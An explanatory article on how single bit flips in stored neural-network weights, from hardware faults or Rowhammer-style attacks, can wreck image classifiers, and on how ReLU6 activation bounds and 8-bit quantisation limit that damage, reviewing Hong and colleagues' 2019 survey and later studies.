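# ReLU6 activation bounds and 8-bit quantisation as defences against bit flips in neural networks

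## How one flipped bit can damage a neural network

A bit flip occurs when a hardware fault or an attack changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. A neural network keeps what it has learned in memory as numbers, often tens of millions of them. Most flips in these numbers have almost no effect, but a few change one number so much that the network's answers become useless. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) found that roughly half of the parameters in a typical image classifier could each cause serious harm if a single bit flipped. The paper also discusses two changes to the network that might limit the harm: using an activation function with a ceiling, such as ReLU6, and storing weights at low precision, for example as 8-bit integers.

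### Weights, activations and ReLU

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of many small units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and applies an activation function f to the total:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation, and it becomes an input to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. After training, the computer reads the same stored values for every new input. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

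ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), is a very common activation function. It changes negative totals to 0 and passes positive totals through unchanged, however large they are. Take a unit with inputs 0.8 and 0.4, weights 0.15625 and 0.3, and a bias of 0.1. Its total is 0.125 + 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.345, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If a fault turned the first weight into an enormous positive number, the total and the ReLU output would be enormous too. In the next layer, the term containing this output would dominate every sum it appears in, and the final scores would hardly depend on the image any more.

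An enormous negative weight usually does less harm than an enormous positive one. It pushes the unit's sum below zero, ReLU replaces the sum with 0, and the network loses only that unit.

### One weight in float32

Most of the networks in the early experiments hold their parameters in float32, the standard 32-bit floating-point format. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. For ordinary values, the number is

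(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(E − 127)

where E is the exponent field read as a whole number. The weight 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so E is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit turns E into 252 and the weight into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, about 5.3 × 10³⁷.

Flipping a mantissa bit changes the weight much less. The largest change moves this weight to 0.21875, and the smallest is about 0.000000015. Hong and colleagues give the example of flipping the 16th mantissa bit of the same weight. If the bits are counted from the low end, the result is 0.15673828. They print 0.15625828, which looks like a misprint.

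The top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and nearly all trained weights are that small, so the dangerous flip is almost always from 0 to 1. This flip multiplies a weight below 1 in magnitude by 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so even a weight very close to zero becomes huge. It turns a weight between 1 and 2 in magnitude into infinity or "not a number", the format's code for an undefined result. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only shrink a weight towards zero, and a flip of the sign bit changes it by twice its own size. Both changes are small in a network whose weights lie mostly between −1 and 1.

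Many networks now run on 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have five exponent bits instead of float32's eight. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight in this format multiplies it by 2¹⁶, so 0.15625 becomes 10,240. This is far smaller than the float32 result but still about 65,000 times the correct value.

### The same weight as an 8-bit integer

8-bit quantisation (int8) replaces each value with an integer code between −128 and 127. A whole group of values shares one real number, the scale, which is the step between neighbouring codes:

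real value = scale × code

The group is often a tensor, an array of numbers such as all the weights of one layer. A simple way to choose the scale is to give code 127 to the largest magnitude in the tensor. If that magnitude is 0.5, the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.00394. The weight 0.15625 is then 39.69 steps from zero, so it rounds to code 40, which represents 0.1575. Rounding causes small errors like this throughout the tensor.

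In binary, code 40 is 00101000. The first bit is the sign bit, which contributes −128 when it is 1 in the usual encoding of signed integers. Flipping it changes the code to 40 − 128 = −88 and the weight to about −0.35.

| Format | Flipped bit | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| float32 (0.15625) | top exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| float32 | next exponent bit | 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| float32 | lowest exponent bit | 0.3125 |
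| float32 | sign bit | −0.15625 |
| float32 | top mantissa bit | 0.21875 |
| int8 (code 40, 0.1575) | sign bit | −0.346 (code −88) |
| int8 | next bit down | 0.409 (code 104) |
| int8 | lowest bit | 0.161 (code 41) |

Flipping one bit of an int8 code changes a weight by at most 128 quantisation steps, slightly more than the largest magnitude in the tensor, because the code has no exponent bits. The size of each step depends on that largest magnitude, however. If a single outlier raised it from 0.5 to 5, every step would be ten times as large, and so would the change in weight from each flip.

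The guarantee also covers only the codes, but quantised networks keep some numbers in wider formats, including the scales and usually the biases, which are commonly 32-bit integers. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) find that the vulnerability of such networks concentrates in these small high-precision tensors.

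### ReLU6 and the idea behind each defence

ReLU6 is ReLU with a ceiling:

ReLU6(x) = min(max(0, x), 6)

ReLU6 is the simplest activation bound, meaning an upper limit on activations. In the earlier example of a unit with inputs 0.8 and 0.4, flipping the top exponent bit of the first weight raises the total to about 4.3 × 10³⁷. ReLU would pass that number to the next layer, whereas ReLU6 passes 6. This is still 17 times the correct value of 0.345, but the next layer can also receive a 6 in normal operation. If the weight were stored as int8 and its sign bit flipped, the total would be about −0.06 and the activation would be 0, with or without the bound.

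Quantising weights to 8 bits is meant to keep a corrupted weight small, and ReLU6 is meant to keep its effect small even if the weight becomes large.

Both defences leave gaps. ReLU6 limits values only where it is applied, and the last layer of a classifier normally has no ReLU, so a corrupted weight there directly affects the class scores. Several units stuck at 6 may also be enough to cause errors in later layers. Quantisation does not stop many moderate errors from adding up. Both defences also change a network in which no bit has flipped, because ReLU6 caps legitimate activations above 6 and int8 quantisation rounds every weight. Experiments are needed to determine whether this reduces accuracy.

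### Where flips come from

Particles produced by cosmic rays and by traces of radioactive material in chip packaging can accidentally flip bits in memory. Engineers also sometimes run memory below its normal voltage to save energy, which causes some cells to lose their values. Attackers can flip bits deliberately by exploiting Rowhammer, a weakness of DRAM, the main memory of most computers, in which intensive access to some memory cells disturbs the contents of cells nearby. They can do this from software, without physical access to the machine.

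Until recently the evidence for Rowhammer came from ordinary processors, while most networks run on graphics processors (GPUs). *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. It tests four of them on five classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights, which sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, into 1,000 classes. Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, multiplying it by 65,536, and either one alone cut the networks' average accuracy from 71.26% to below 0.1%. The other two hit the mantissa and left the average at 71.24%. These results show that the damage calculated on the previous pages also occurs on real hardware.

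These figures are worst cases. For each flip and network, Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts, each on a different weight, and reported the most damaging one. For one of the two exponent flips, eight attempts were enough for near-total loss on average. They found no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. None of the flips they did find lined up with the top exponent bit of a float32 weight, so those flips could do little damage to float32 networks, though the researchers expected a longer search to find one that did line up.

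They also worked with error correction switched off. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits that let the hardware repair a single flip. On the A6000 it slowed machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10%. Nvidia recommended it as the remedy, but later attacks have weakened the case for relying on it. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims reports a study in which error correction could slow an attack but not stop it. In *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, Amir (2026) describes GPUThor, which weakens the case further. Sims adds that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside the laboratory.

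Accidental flips look like a smaller worry in a well-run data centre. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed 855 days of logs from an AI cluster at the University of Illinois. The cluster's 848 Nvidia Ampere GPUs logged only 32 double-bit errors, which error correction can detect but not repair. Measured by average time between errors, GPU memory was over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, excluding a class of memory error that came almost entirely from one GPU. The hardware corrects single-bit errors without logging them, so the study gives no rate for the flips that would matter on a machine without error correction. The main reasons to protect the network itself are therefore attacks, cheaper or low-voltage hardware without error correction, and the chance that error correction fails.

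### Random flips, chosen flips and faults in computation

Bit flips can be random or chosen for the damage they do. The same network can appear robust to random flips but vulnerable to chosen ones, because random flips test the average case and chosen flips test the worst case.

Hong and colleagues similarly distinguish "blind" attackers, who cannot control where a flip lands, from "surgical" ones, who can hit an intended location. They treat knowledge of the network separately. An attacker who controls the location but does not know the weights can still aim for a top exponent bit. Many real situations also give an attacker only some of these advantages. In the GPUHammer experiment, for example, the hardware fixed the flip's position within a number, the weight it hit was random, and the experimenters kept the best of 50 tries.

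Most of the evidence before 2019 measured average damage, and it was reassuring. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, a classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. Hong (2020) objects in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* that such averages don't show how much damage the worst single flip can do. They also depend heavily on the kind of error and the number format. If 2,600 uniformly random flips fell on unprotected float32 weights, about 80 would hit a weight's top exponent bit, and the network would probably lose more than 5% accuracy.

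How long the damage lasts depends on what the fault corrupts. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every input until someone reloads the network from a clean copy. A fault during computation, such as in a multiplier or a temporarily stored activation, normally spoils the result for only one input. An activation bound can limit both kinds of error if the error produces an excessive activation before the bound. Storing weights as 8-bit codes limits only the error from a flip in those codes. An int8 network holds products and sums in wider integers, where a fault can cause a larger error. Most experiments on the two defences concern stored weights.

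### How the experiments measure damage

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy with no flipped bits. The basic measure of harm is the relative accuracy drop, the accuracy lost to a flip as a share of clean accuracy:

relative accuracy drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy after the flip) / clean accuracy

Hong and colleagues call a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits, alone, causes a relative accuracy drop above 10%. A fall from 80% to 72% is a relative drop of exactly 10%. They justify the threshold by citing earlier work on a different attack, in which adversaries who tampered with training data struggled to reduce a network's accuracy by more than 10%.

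The share of vulnerable parameters can be much higher than the probability that a random flip does harm. If half of the parameters in a float32 network are vulnerable, each through only one of its 32 bits, a random flip has about a 1.6% chance of causing that damage. The share hardly matters if an attacker can choose which bit to flip, since one vulnerable parameter is enough. Accuracy drops of 11% and 99% also count equally towards the share, because both exceed the threshold. A defence can therefore make the typical flip much less harmful without changing the share, or lower the share without making the typical flip much less harmful.

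Some experiments use a stricter threshold, chance accuracy, which is what a classifier would score by always guessing the most common class. Abumandour and colleagues count an attack as successful when the network's accuracy falls to that level. Chance accuracy is 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% for ImageNet, which is close to the final accuracy of the networks in the GPUHammer experiment. The relative accuracy drop therefore depends on the number of classes. A ten-class network that falls from 90% to chance has a relative drop of 89%, while an ImageNet network that falls from 71% to chance has one of 99.9%, although both now do no better than guessing.

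Large numbers of random flips are usually described by the bit error rate, the probability that any given stored bit is flipped. The ImageNet version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has about 61 million parameters. At a bit error rate of one in a million, its float32 weights would suffer about 2,000 flips, some 61 of them in top exponent bits. The int8 version has a quarter as many bits and would suffer about 490 flips, again with some 61 in the most significant bit, which is the sign bit. The int8 network therefore suffers fewer flips in total at the same bit error rate. If both networks are given the same number of flips instead, about four times as many land in int8 sign bits as in float32 top exponent bits.

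## The 2019 survey of single-bit damage in 19 image classifiers

Hong and colleagues wanted to find the most damage that one flipped bit can do. They flipped one bit at a time in 19 trained image classifiers and measured the accuracy after each flip. They proposed activation bounds and low-precision weights as defences, based on which flips did the damage and in which networks.

### The networks and the shortcuts

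Eight of the networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Six sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and five sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. All of them store their parameters in float32. Several of the smaller networks are variants of a common base network, with changes such as a different width or activation function, so comparing them with the base shows the effect of each change.

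The MNIST networks are small enough to test completely. The base network has 21,840 parameters and therefore 698,880 bits. Hong and colleagues flipped every one of these bits in turn and ran each damaged network on all 10,000 validation images, which the network had not seen in training. The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for the ImageNet version of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. They therefore took three shortcuts with the larger networks:

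- For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they measured accuracy on a random tenth of the validation images from each class.
- They flipped only the exponent bits in the CIFAR-10 networks, and only the top exponent bit in the ImageNet networks.
- In the ImageNet networks, they tested a random sample of 20,000 parameters. They drew five such samples and averaged the results.

For VGG16, these shortcuts reduce the work by a factor of more than 400,000.

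### How many parameters were vulnerable

The table gives the share of vulnerable parameters in each network and the largest relative accuracy drop that a single flip caused.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Vulnerable share | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 21,840 | 50.2% | 98% |
| MNIST | Base, twice as wide | 85,670 | 50.0% | 99% |
| MNIST | Base with PReLU | 21,843 | 99.2% | 99% |
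| MNIST | Base with dropout | 21,840 | 49.3% | 99% |
| MNIST | Base with dropout and batch normalisation | 21,962 | 51.0% | 99% |
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 61,706 | 46.8% | 99% |
| MNIST | LeNet5 with dropout | 61,706 | 45.1% | 99% |
| MNIST | LeNet5 with dropout and batch normalisation | 62,598 | 49.0% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Base | 776,394 | 46.8% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Base, half as wide | 197,726 | 46.7% | 93% |
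| CIFAR-10 | Base with dropout | 776,394 | 40.5% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Base with dropout and batch normalisation | 777,806 | 46.0% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 2.5 million | 47.3% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 14.7 million | 46.2% | 99% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 61.1 million | 47.3% | 100% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 138.4 million | 42.1% | 99% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 47.8% | 100% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet161 | 28.9 million | 49.0% | 100% |
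| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 27.2 million | 40.8% | 100% |

The shares all lie between 40% and 51%, except for that of the network with PReLU, an activation function discussed below. InceptionV3 has the lowest share of the ImageNet networks, partly because it contains auxiliary classifiers used only in training. When Hong and colleagues left out their parameters, InceptionV3's share rose to 46.5%.

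Many flips did far more damage than the 10% relative drop in accuracy used to classify a parameter as vulnerable. In LeNet5, about 40% of the parameters could cause a drop above 50%. In ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, the share of vulnerable parameters hardly changed when the researchers raised the threshold to 80%. Some flips pushed accuracy below chance. A 94% drop leaves the CIFAR-10 base network with an accuracy of about 5%, half of what random guessing would score.

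*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied the same 10% criterion to newly trained networks and found similar shares of vulnerable parameters. The shares were 48.3% in a small MNIST network, 40.1% in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and 43.7% in DeiT-tiny, an image classifier that uses the transformer architecture behind today's language models. The paper reports 43.4% for ResNet50, but its own counts (5.3 million of 13.79 million parameters) give about 38%. The study extends the 2019 result to new networks but doesn't check the method independently, because Hong co-wrote it and it reuses the 2019 shortcuts.

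### Why the top exponent bit does the damage

Nearly all of the serious damage came from the top exponent bit. Hong and colleagues also counted damaging flips by direction in three MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks. All of the roughly 1.56 million flips that caused a relative drop above 10% changed a 0 to a 1, and none changed a 1 to a 0. (The count they print for the CIFAR-10 base network is smaller than its number of vulnerable parameters, which is impossible. It probably belongs to the dropout variant.)

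The float32 format explains both findings. Nearly every weight has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and flipping any other exponent bit can do far less harm than flipping that one. A weight with a magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2 has an exponent field between 01110000 and 01111111. The three bits after the top one are all 1, so flipping one of them can only shrink the weight. Flipping any of the last four bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2, 4, 16 or 256, depending on the bit. The result stays below 2 because the exponent field cannot exceed 01111111 while its top bit is 0. For example, a weight of 0.002 can grow to 0.512, which is a large relative change but a normal size for a weight.

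*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that the top exponent bit is also the weak point in two language models, GPT2 and Llama3.2. Faults in that bit during computation silently corrupted the output in up to 23.4% of cases for GPT2 and 24.2% for Llama3.2, which was 26.5 and 95.8 times the rate for low-order bits.

### Why positive weights are more dangerous

Only about half of the weights are vulnerable, even though almost all of them have a 0 in their top exponent bit, apparently because ReLU discards huge negative totals. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a huge negative weight in the next layer can only lower a unit's total. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that positive weights in LeNet5 were vulnerable more often than negative ones. Since roughly half of a typical network's weights are positive, this would also explain why the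 vulnerable share is so similar across architectures.

PReLU provided a direct test of this explanation. It leaves positive totals unchanged, like ReLU, but multiplies negative ones by a slope c that the network learns in training:

PReLU(x) = x if x > 0, and c·x otherwise

If c is 0.25, a corrupted total of −10³⁷ becomes −2.5 × 10³⁶, which still outweighs everything else in the next layer. When Hong and colleagues trained the MNIST base network with PReLU in place of ReLU, which added only three parameters, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. This near doubling is what one would expect if ReLU had been protecting the network from corrupted negative weights, though they tested only one small architecture.

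Negative weights were also vulnerable in LeNet5's first and last layers. For the first layer, Hong and colleagues suggest that corrupting a weight resembles corrupting the input image. A simpler explanation may be that programmers often centre pixel values on zero, which makes some of them negative. A huge negative weight multiplied by a negative pixel gives a huge positive product.

Because the last layer has no ReLU, a huge negative score for one class remains, and the network stops choosing that class. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, studied this effect in the final biases of a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. After a top-bit flip in a class's bias, the network never chose that class if the bias had been negative and always chose it if the bias had been positive.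 Using only the signs of the biases and the frequency of each class, they predicted that such flips would change the labels of 37% of pixels on average, and they measured 34%.

In a classifier with ten equally common classes, losing one class reduces accuracy by about a tenth, which is right at the threshold for a vulnerable parameter, but with 1,000 classes the reduction is only about a thousandth. Negative weights in the last layer therefore probably count as vulnerable only in the smaller networks.

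### Width, dropout and batch normalisation

Hong and colleagues compared two pairs of networks in which one was twice as wide as the other, and found almost the same share of vulnerable parameters within each pair. The wider MNIST network has about four times as many parameters as the base, and the number of vulnerable ones also grew about fourfold, from 10,972 to 42,812. A wider network has more units in each layer, but the ordinary terms they add to a sum do little to offset a term of 10³⁷.

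They also tested two common training techniques that tend to keep weights small. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network so that they stay in a similar range:

output = γ(x − μ)/√v + β

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of x, and γ and β are parameters that the network learns.

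Neither dropout nor batch normalisation helped much. The largest improvement was in the CIFAR-10 base network, where dropout reduced the vulnerable share from 46.8% to 40.5%, but adding batch normalisation raised it again to 46.0%. In the MNIST base network, using both slightly increased the share. Smaller weights offer little protection because a bit flip can turn even a weight of 0.001 into about 3.4 × 10³⁵. After training, batch normalisation can't scale such a value back down because it uses a fixed mean and variance from the training data.

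### What the shortcuts can miss

The survey tested only the top exponent bit in the ImageNet networks, so it may have missed parameters that are vulnerable through another bit. Hong and colleagues therefore call their counts conservative, but the MNIST results suggest that they missed few such parameters. In LeNet5, for example, they found 28,902 damaging flips in the sign and exponent bits across 28,879 vulnerable parameters, so hardly any parameter had more than one damaging bit.

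Other networks may be more sensitive to bit flips. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports that 0-to-1 flips in lower exponent bits also caused noticeable errors in some layers, especially when the flip raised a parameter's magnitude above 1. In the road-scene network, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that flips in the sign bit, the lowest exponent bit and the top three mantissa bits sometimes changed the output significantly. However, both studies counted changes in individual pixel labels, which can reveal much smaller effects than a 10% drop in accuracy.

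A single sample of 20,000 parameters estimates the overall share with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, but it can easily miss a small group of unusually sensitive parameters. The multipliers γ in batch normalisation may be such a group. ResNet50 has about 26,600 of them among its 25.6 million parameters, so a sample of 20,000 would contain only about 20. Hong and colleagues found that flips in the stored means and variances did negligible damage, and describe batch-normalisation parameters as resilient. In the road-scene network, by contrast, γ was the most sensitive kind of parameter. Many of its values lie between 1 and 2, where a flip in the top exponent bit produces "not a number", which spreads through the rest of the network.

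Later studies sampled more carefully. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues made 1,550 flips in each of the road-scene network's 100 groups of parameters, enough for a 2.5% margin of error in every group. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) also grouped values by size, because flipping the same bit can be harmless for one value and severe for another, even within the same layer. This reduced the number of flips needed by a factor of up to 72.

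Measuring accuracy on a tenth of the images should matter less, since it mainly affects flips close to the 10% threshold. However, all five ImageNet networks scored between 4 and 15 percentage points lower on the sampled images than on the full set, a gap too large to be chance with 5,000 images. If the researchers used the same sample before and after each flip, the gap should have little effect on the relative drops in accuracy.

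### From the findings to two defences

For the ImageNet version of VGG16, Hong and colleagues estimated a chance of about 1.3% that a single random flip hits a dangerous bit. But when they simulated an attacker who caused repeated flips without controlling where they landed, 62% of runs caused a relative drop in accuracy of more than 10%. That share varied by memory chip, from 1 run in 25 to 24 in 25.

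Hardware and operating systems can offer some protection against such attacks, but the researchers argued that these defences often require changes across a cloud provider's whole infrastructure and may not stop other kinds of fault. They therefore looked for changes to the network itself, and drew two hypotheses from the survey.

The survey tested two kinds of defence, bounded activations and low-precision weights. The comparison of ReLU and PReLU suggested the first. If discarding huge negative activations protects about half of the parameters, then capping huge positive ones, as ReLU6 does, might protect most of the rest. The survey tested ReLU6 and other activation bounds. The second defence was based on the positions of the damaging bits. The damage depends on a flip making a weight enormous, which a format without exponent bits should prevent, so the survey also tested 8-bit quantisation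 and binarisation, which stores each weight as one of only two values.

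## Replacing ReLU with ReLU6 in three networks

To test whether capping activations would protect most of the remaining parameters, Hong and colleagues changed the activation function in three of their 19 networks: the MNIST base network and the ImageNet versions of AlexNet and VGG16. They mainly used ReLU6, which engineers had adopted years earlier for reasons unrelated to bit flips.

### Where ReLU6 came from

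In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, Krizhevsky (2010) capped ReLU at 6 while training a network on small photographs. He found that the cap encouraged the network to learn sparse features, which are zero for most images, earlier in training. Earlier work had described a ReLU unit as the sum of infinitely many on-off units, and the cap amounts to keeping only six of them. Krizhevsky gave no particular reason for choosing six. When he reused the first layer in a classifier, he lowered the cap to 1 because the wider range led the classifier to memorise its training images. The lower cap lost little information, since few activations in that layer exceeded 1.

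ReLU6 later became popular in neural networks that run on phones, which often store activations as 8-bit codes. A ceiling of 6 keeps the step between neighbouring codes at about 0.024. Without it, a few activations of 60 would make the step ten times as large. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, built such limits into the layers of Google's 8-bit networks. Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *MobileNetV2*, chose ReLU6 for "its robustness when used with low-precision computation". By the time of *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), almost every software and hardware framework offered a fast version of ReLU6, so trying it as a defence took little engineering work.

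### What the ceiling guarantees

Suppose a bit flip changes a unit's activation from a to a′. ReLU6 keeps both numbers between 0 and 6, so they differ by at most 6. A unit in the next layer multiplies the activation by a connecting weight v, and its total therefore changes by

|v(a′ − a)| ≤ 6|v|

If |v| is 0.05, the total shifts by at most 0.3, however large the corrupted weight is. With plain ReLU, the activation of 4.3 × 10³⁷ in the earlier example would shift the same total by about 2.1 × 10³⁶.

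The next layer's activations are also capped at 6, so the error cannot keep growing as it moves through the network. It can still spread, because many neurons in the next layer usually take the corrupted activation as input, and each one's total shifts by up to 6 times its connecting weight. A shift of 0.3 is small in a network where a neuron's total normally varies by several units from image to image, and large in one where it normally varies by 0.1. The inequality limits the size of an error but doesn't determine how many images the network will misclassify.

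Corrupted weights tend to do more harm in convolutional layers than in fully connected layers. Each weight in a fully connected layer belongs to a single unit, but a convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and uses the same weights at every position. The outputs of one filter form a channel, a map of where the filter's pattern appears. If one weight in the filter becomes enormous and positive, the output jumps to 6 at every position where that weight multiplies a positive input. A channel that should mark a few places in the image may then be 6 almost everywhere. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, cite earlier findings that convolution can spread a single flipped bit across much of a channel.

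The MNIST base network uses 5 × 5 filters, so each unit in the next convolutional layer takes 25 inputs from the stuck channel. If all 25 connecting weights were 0.05, the total could shift by 25 × 0.05 × 6 = 7.5, which is more than the entire range of ReLU6. Real filters mix positive and negative weights, so the shifts partly cancel. But the first layer has only ten channels, so one stuck channel corrupts a tenth of the second layer's input.

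### Infinity and "not a number"

The guarantee does not cover weights between 1 and 2 in magnitude. When the top exponent bit flips, a weight of exactly 1 or −1 becomes plus or minus infinity, and any other weight in this range becomes "not a number" (NaN).

ReLU6 handles infinity correctly, since min(∞, 6) is 6 and max(0, −∞) is 0. However, infinity often turns into NaN before it reaches the activation function, because ReLU layers produce many exact zeros and infinity times zero is NaN.

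How ReLU6 handles NaN depends on its implementation. One natural version returns 0 if x is below 0, 6 if x is above 6, and x otherwise. Both comparisons are false when x is NaN, so this version returns NaN. The standard C functions fmax and fmin ignore NaN when their other argument is an ordinary number, so a version that computes fmin(fmax(x, 0), 6) would return 0. If ReLU6 returns NaN, every weighted sum that includes it also becomes NaN, even where its weight is 0, and the class scores soon become meaningless.

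ReLU6 does prevent another cause of NaN. With plain ReLU, huge activations can produce both plus and minus infinity within the same sum in a later layer, and adding them gives NaN. ReLU6 caps activations at 6, so later layers never receive activations that large.

Hong and colleagues do not discuss infinities or NaN, and the problem was unlikely to appear in their three networks, none of which uses batch normalisation, whose multipliers γ often lie between 1 and 2. However, *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2024) cites neutron-beam experiments in which hardware faults produced infinite and NaN values inside networks.

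### The experiment and its results

Hong and colleagues trained some networks from scratch with the new activation functions. In others, they replaced ReLU with the new functions after training and left the weights unchanged.

Besides ReLU6, they tested two other bounded functions. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1:

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

ReLU-A works like ReLU6 but has an adjustable ceiling A:

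ReLU-A(x) = min(max(0, x), A)

For each layer, they set A to the largest activation they observed there in normal operation.

They flipped every bit of the MNIST networks and used the survey's shortcuts for AlexNet and VGG16, including the samples of 20,000 parameters. The ImageNet rows below give clean accuracy as top-1, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5, the share whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring.

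| Network | Activation function | Method | Clean accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST base | ReLU | trained | 98.13% | 10,972 (50.2%) |
| MNIST base | ReLU6 | trained | 98.16% | 313 (1.4%) |
| MNIST base | Tanh | trained | 97.25% | 507 (2.3%) |
| MNIST base | ReLU6 | swapped in | 95.71% | 542 (2.5%) |
| AlexNet | ReLU | original | 56.52% (top-5: 79.07%) | 9,467 (47.34%) |
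| AlexNet | ReLU6 | swapped in | 39.80% (top-5: 65.82%) | 560 (2.8%) |
| AlexNet | ReLU-A | swapped in | 56.52% (top-5: 79.07%) | 1,063 (5.32%) |
| VGG16 | ReLU | original | 64.28% (top-5: 86.56%) | 8,227 (41.13%) |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | swapped in | 38.58% (top-5: 64.84%) | 2,339 (11.67%) |
| VGG16 | ReLU-A | swapped in | 64.28% (top-5: 86.56%) | 2,427 (12.14%) |

Every bounded function greatly reduced the share of vulnerable parameters, which supports the explanation that bit flips cause damage by producing very large activations. Training the MNIST network with ReLU6 worked best, eliminating 97% of the vulnerable parameters without reducing accuracy.

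### The cost of swapping in ReLU6

Replacing ReLU with ReLU6 lowered top-1 accuracy in the two ImageNet networks, by about 17 percentage points in AlexNet and about 26 in VGG16. These are relative drops of 30% and 40%, whereas a bit flip counts as damaging if it causes a relative drop of only 10%. For someone worried about one random flip, the replacement would do more harm than good, because such a flip has about a 1.3% chance of seriously damaging an unprotected VGG16, while ReLU6 lowers the network's accuracy by about 26 points every time it runs.

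AlexNet's accuracy loss may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Its baseline of 56.52% comes from the full validation set, but it scored 51.12% on the sample of images used in the main survey. If the ReLU6 figure comes from that sample, the swap lowered accuracy by about 11 points. The same problem is unlikely for VGG16, because its baseline of 64.28% was measured on sampled images.

The networks lost accuracy because their normal activations exceed 6. A network trained with ReLU can use the difference between an activation of 8 and one of 40, but ReLU6 turns both into 6. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and clip their own activations too. AlexNet applies the activation function in seven layers and VGG16 in 15, which may be why VGG16 lost more.

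The vulnerable shares are also hard to compare, because Hong and colleagues measure each drop relative to the clean accuracy of the modified network. In VGG16 with ReLU, a flip counts as damaging if it lowers accuracy by more than 6.4 points. After the swap to ReLU6, the threshold is only 3.9 points. The lower threshold makes the comparison slightly unfair to ReLU6, but measuring drops this way also means that a parameter can count as safe in a network that has already lost 40% of its accuracy. In their introduction, Hong and colleagues cite the fall in AlexNet's vulnerable share from 47% to 3% without mentioning the lost accuracy, although they report it with the results.

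The swap's effect on clean accuracy in the MNIST network is unclear, because the paper reports the original ReLU version's clean accuracy as 98.13% in this experiment and 95.71% in the main survey. Both tables list 10,972 vulnerable parameters, so they probably describe the same trained network. In the main survey, 98.13% is the accuracy of the PReLU version, which suggests a copying error. If the correct baseline is 98.13%, swapping in ReLU6 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. If it is 95.71%, the swap did not lower accuracy, and activations above 6 must have been rare or unimportant in this network.

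### Training with ReLU6 from the start

Training with ReLU6 lets the weights adapt to its ceiling of 6. A unit's weighted sum can still exceed 6, but the network learns not to depend on differences above that level. On MNIST, this caused no loss of accuracy. That is weak evidence for larger networks, because MNIST is an easy task and Hong and colleagues did not retrain AlexNet or VGG16.

Later experiments suggest that ReLU6 also reduces accuracy only slightly on harder tasks. Iurada and colleagues trained DeepLabV3, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, with ReLU and with ReLU6, starting from a pre-trained network in both cases. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. With no faults, ReLU6 reduced this score from 78.03% to 77.66% on computer-generated scenes and from 72.62% to 71.73% on real ones. Both differences are about as large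 as the variation between repeated runs. However, they also cite an earlier study of the same kind of task in which a fixed ceiling on activations could hinder training and reduce accuracy.

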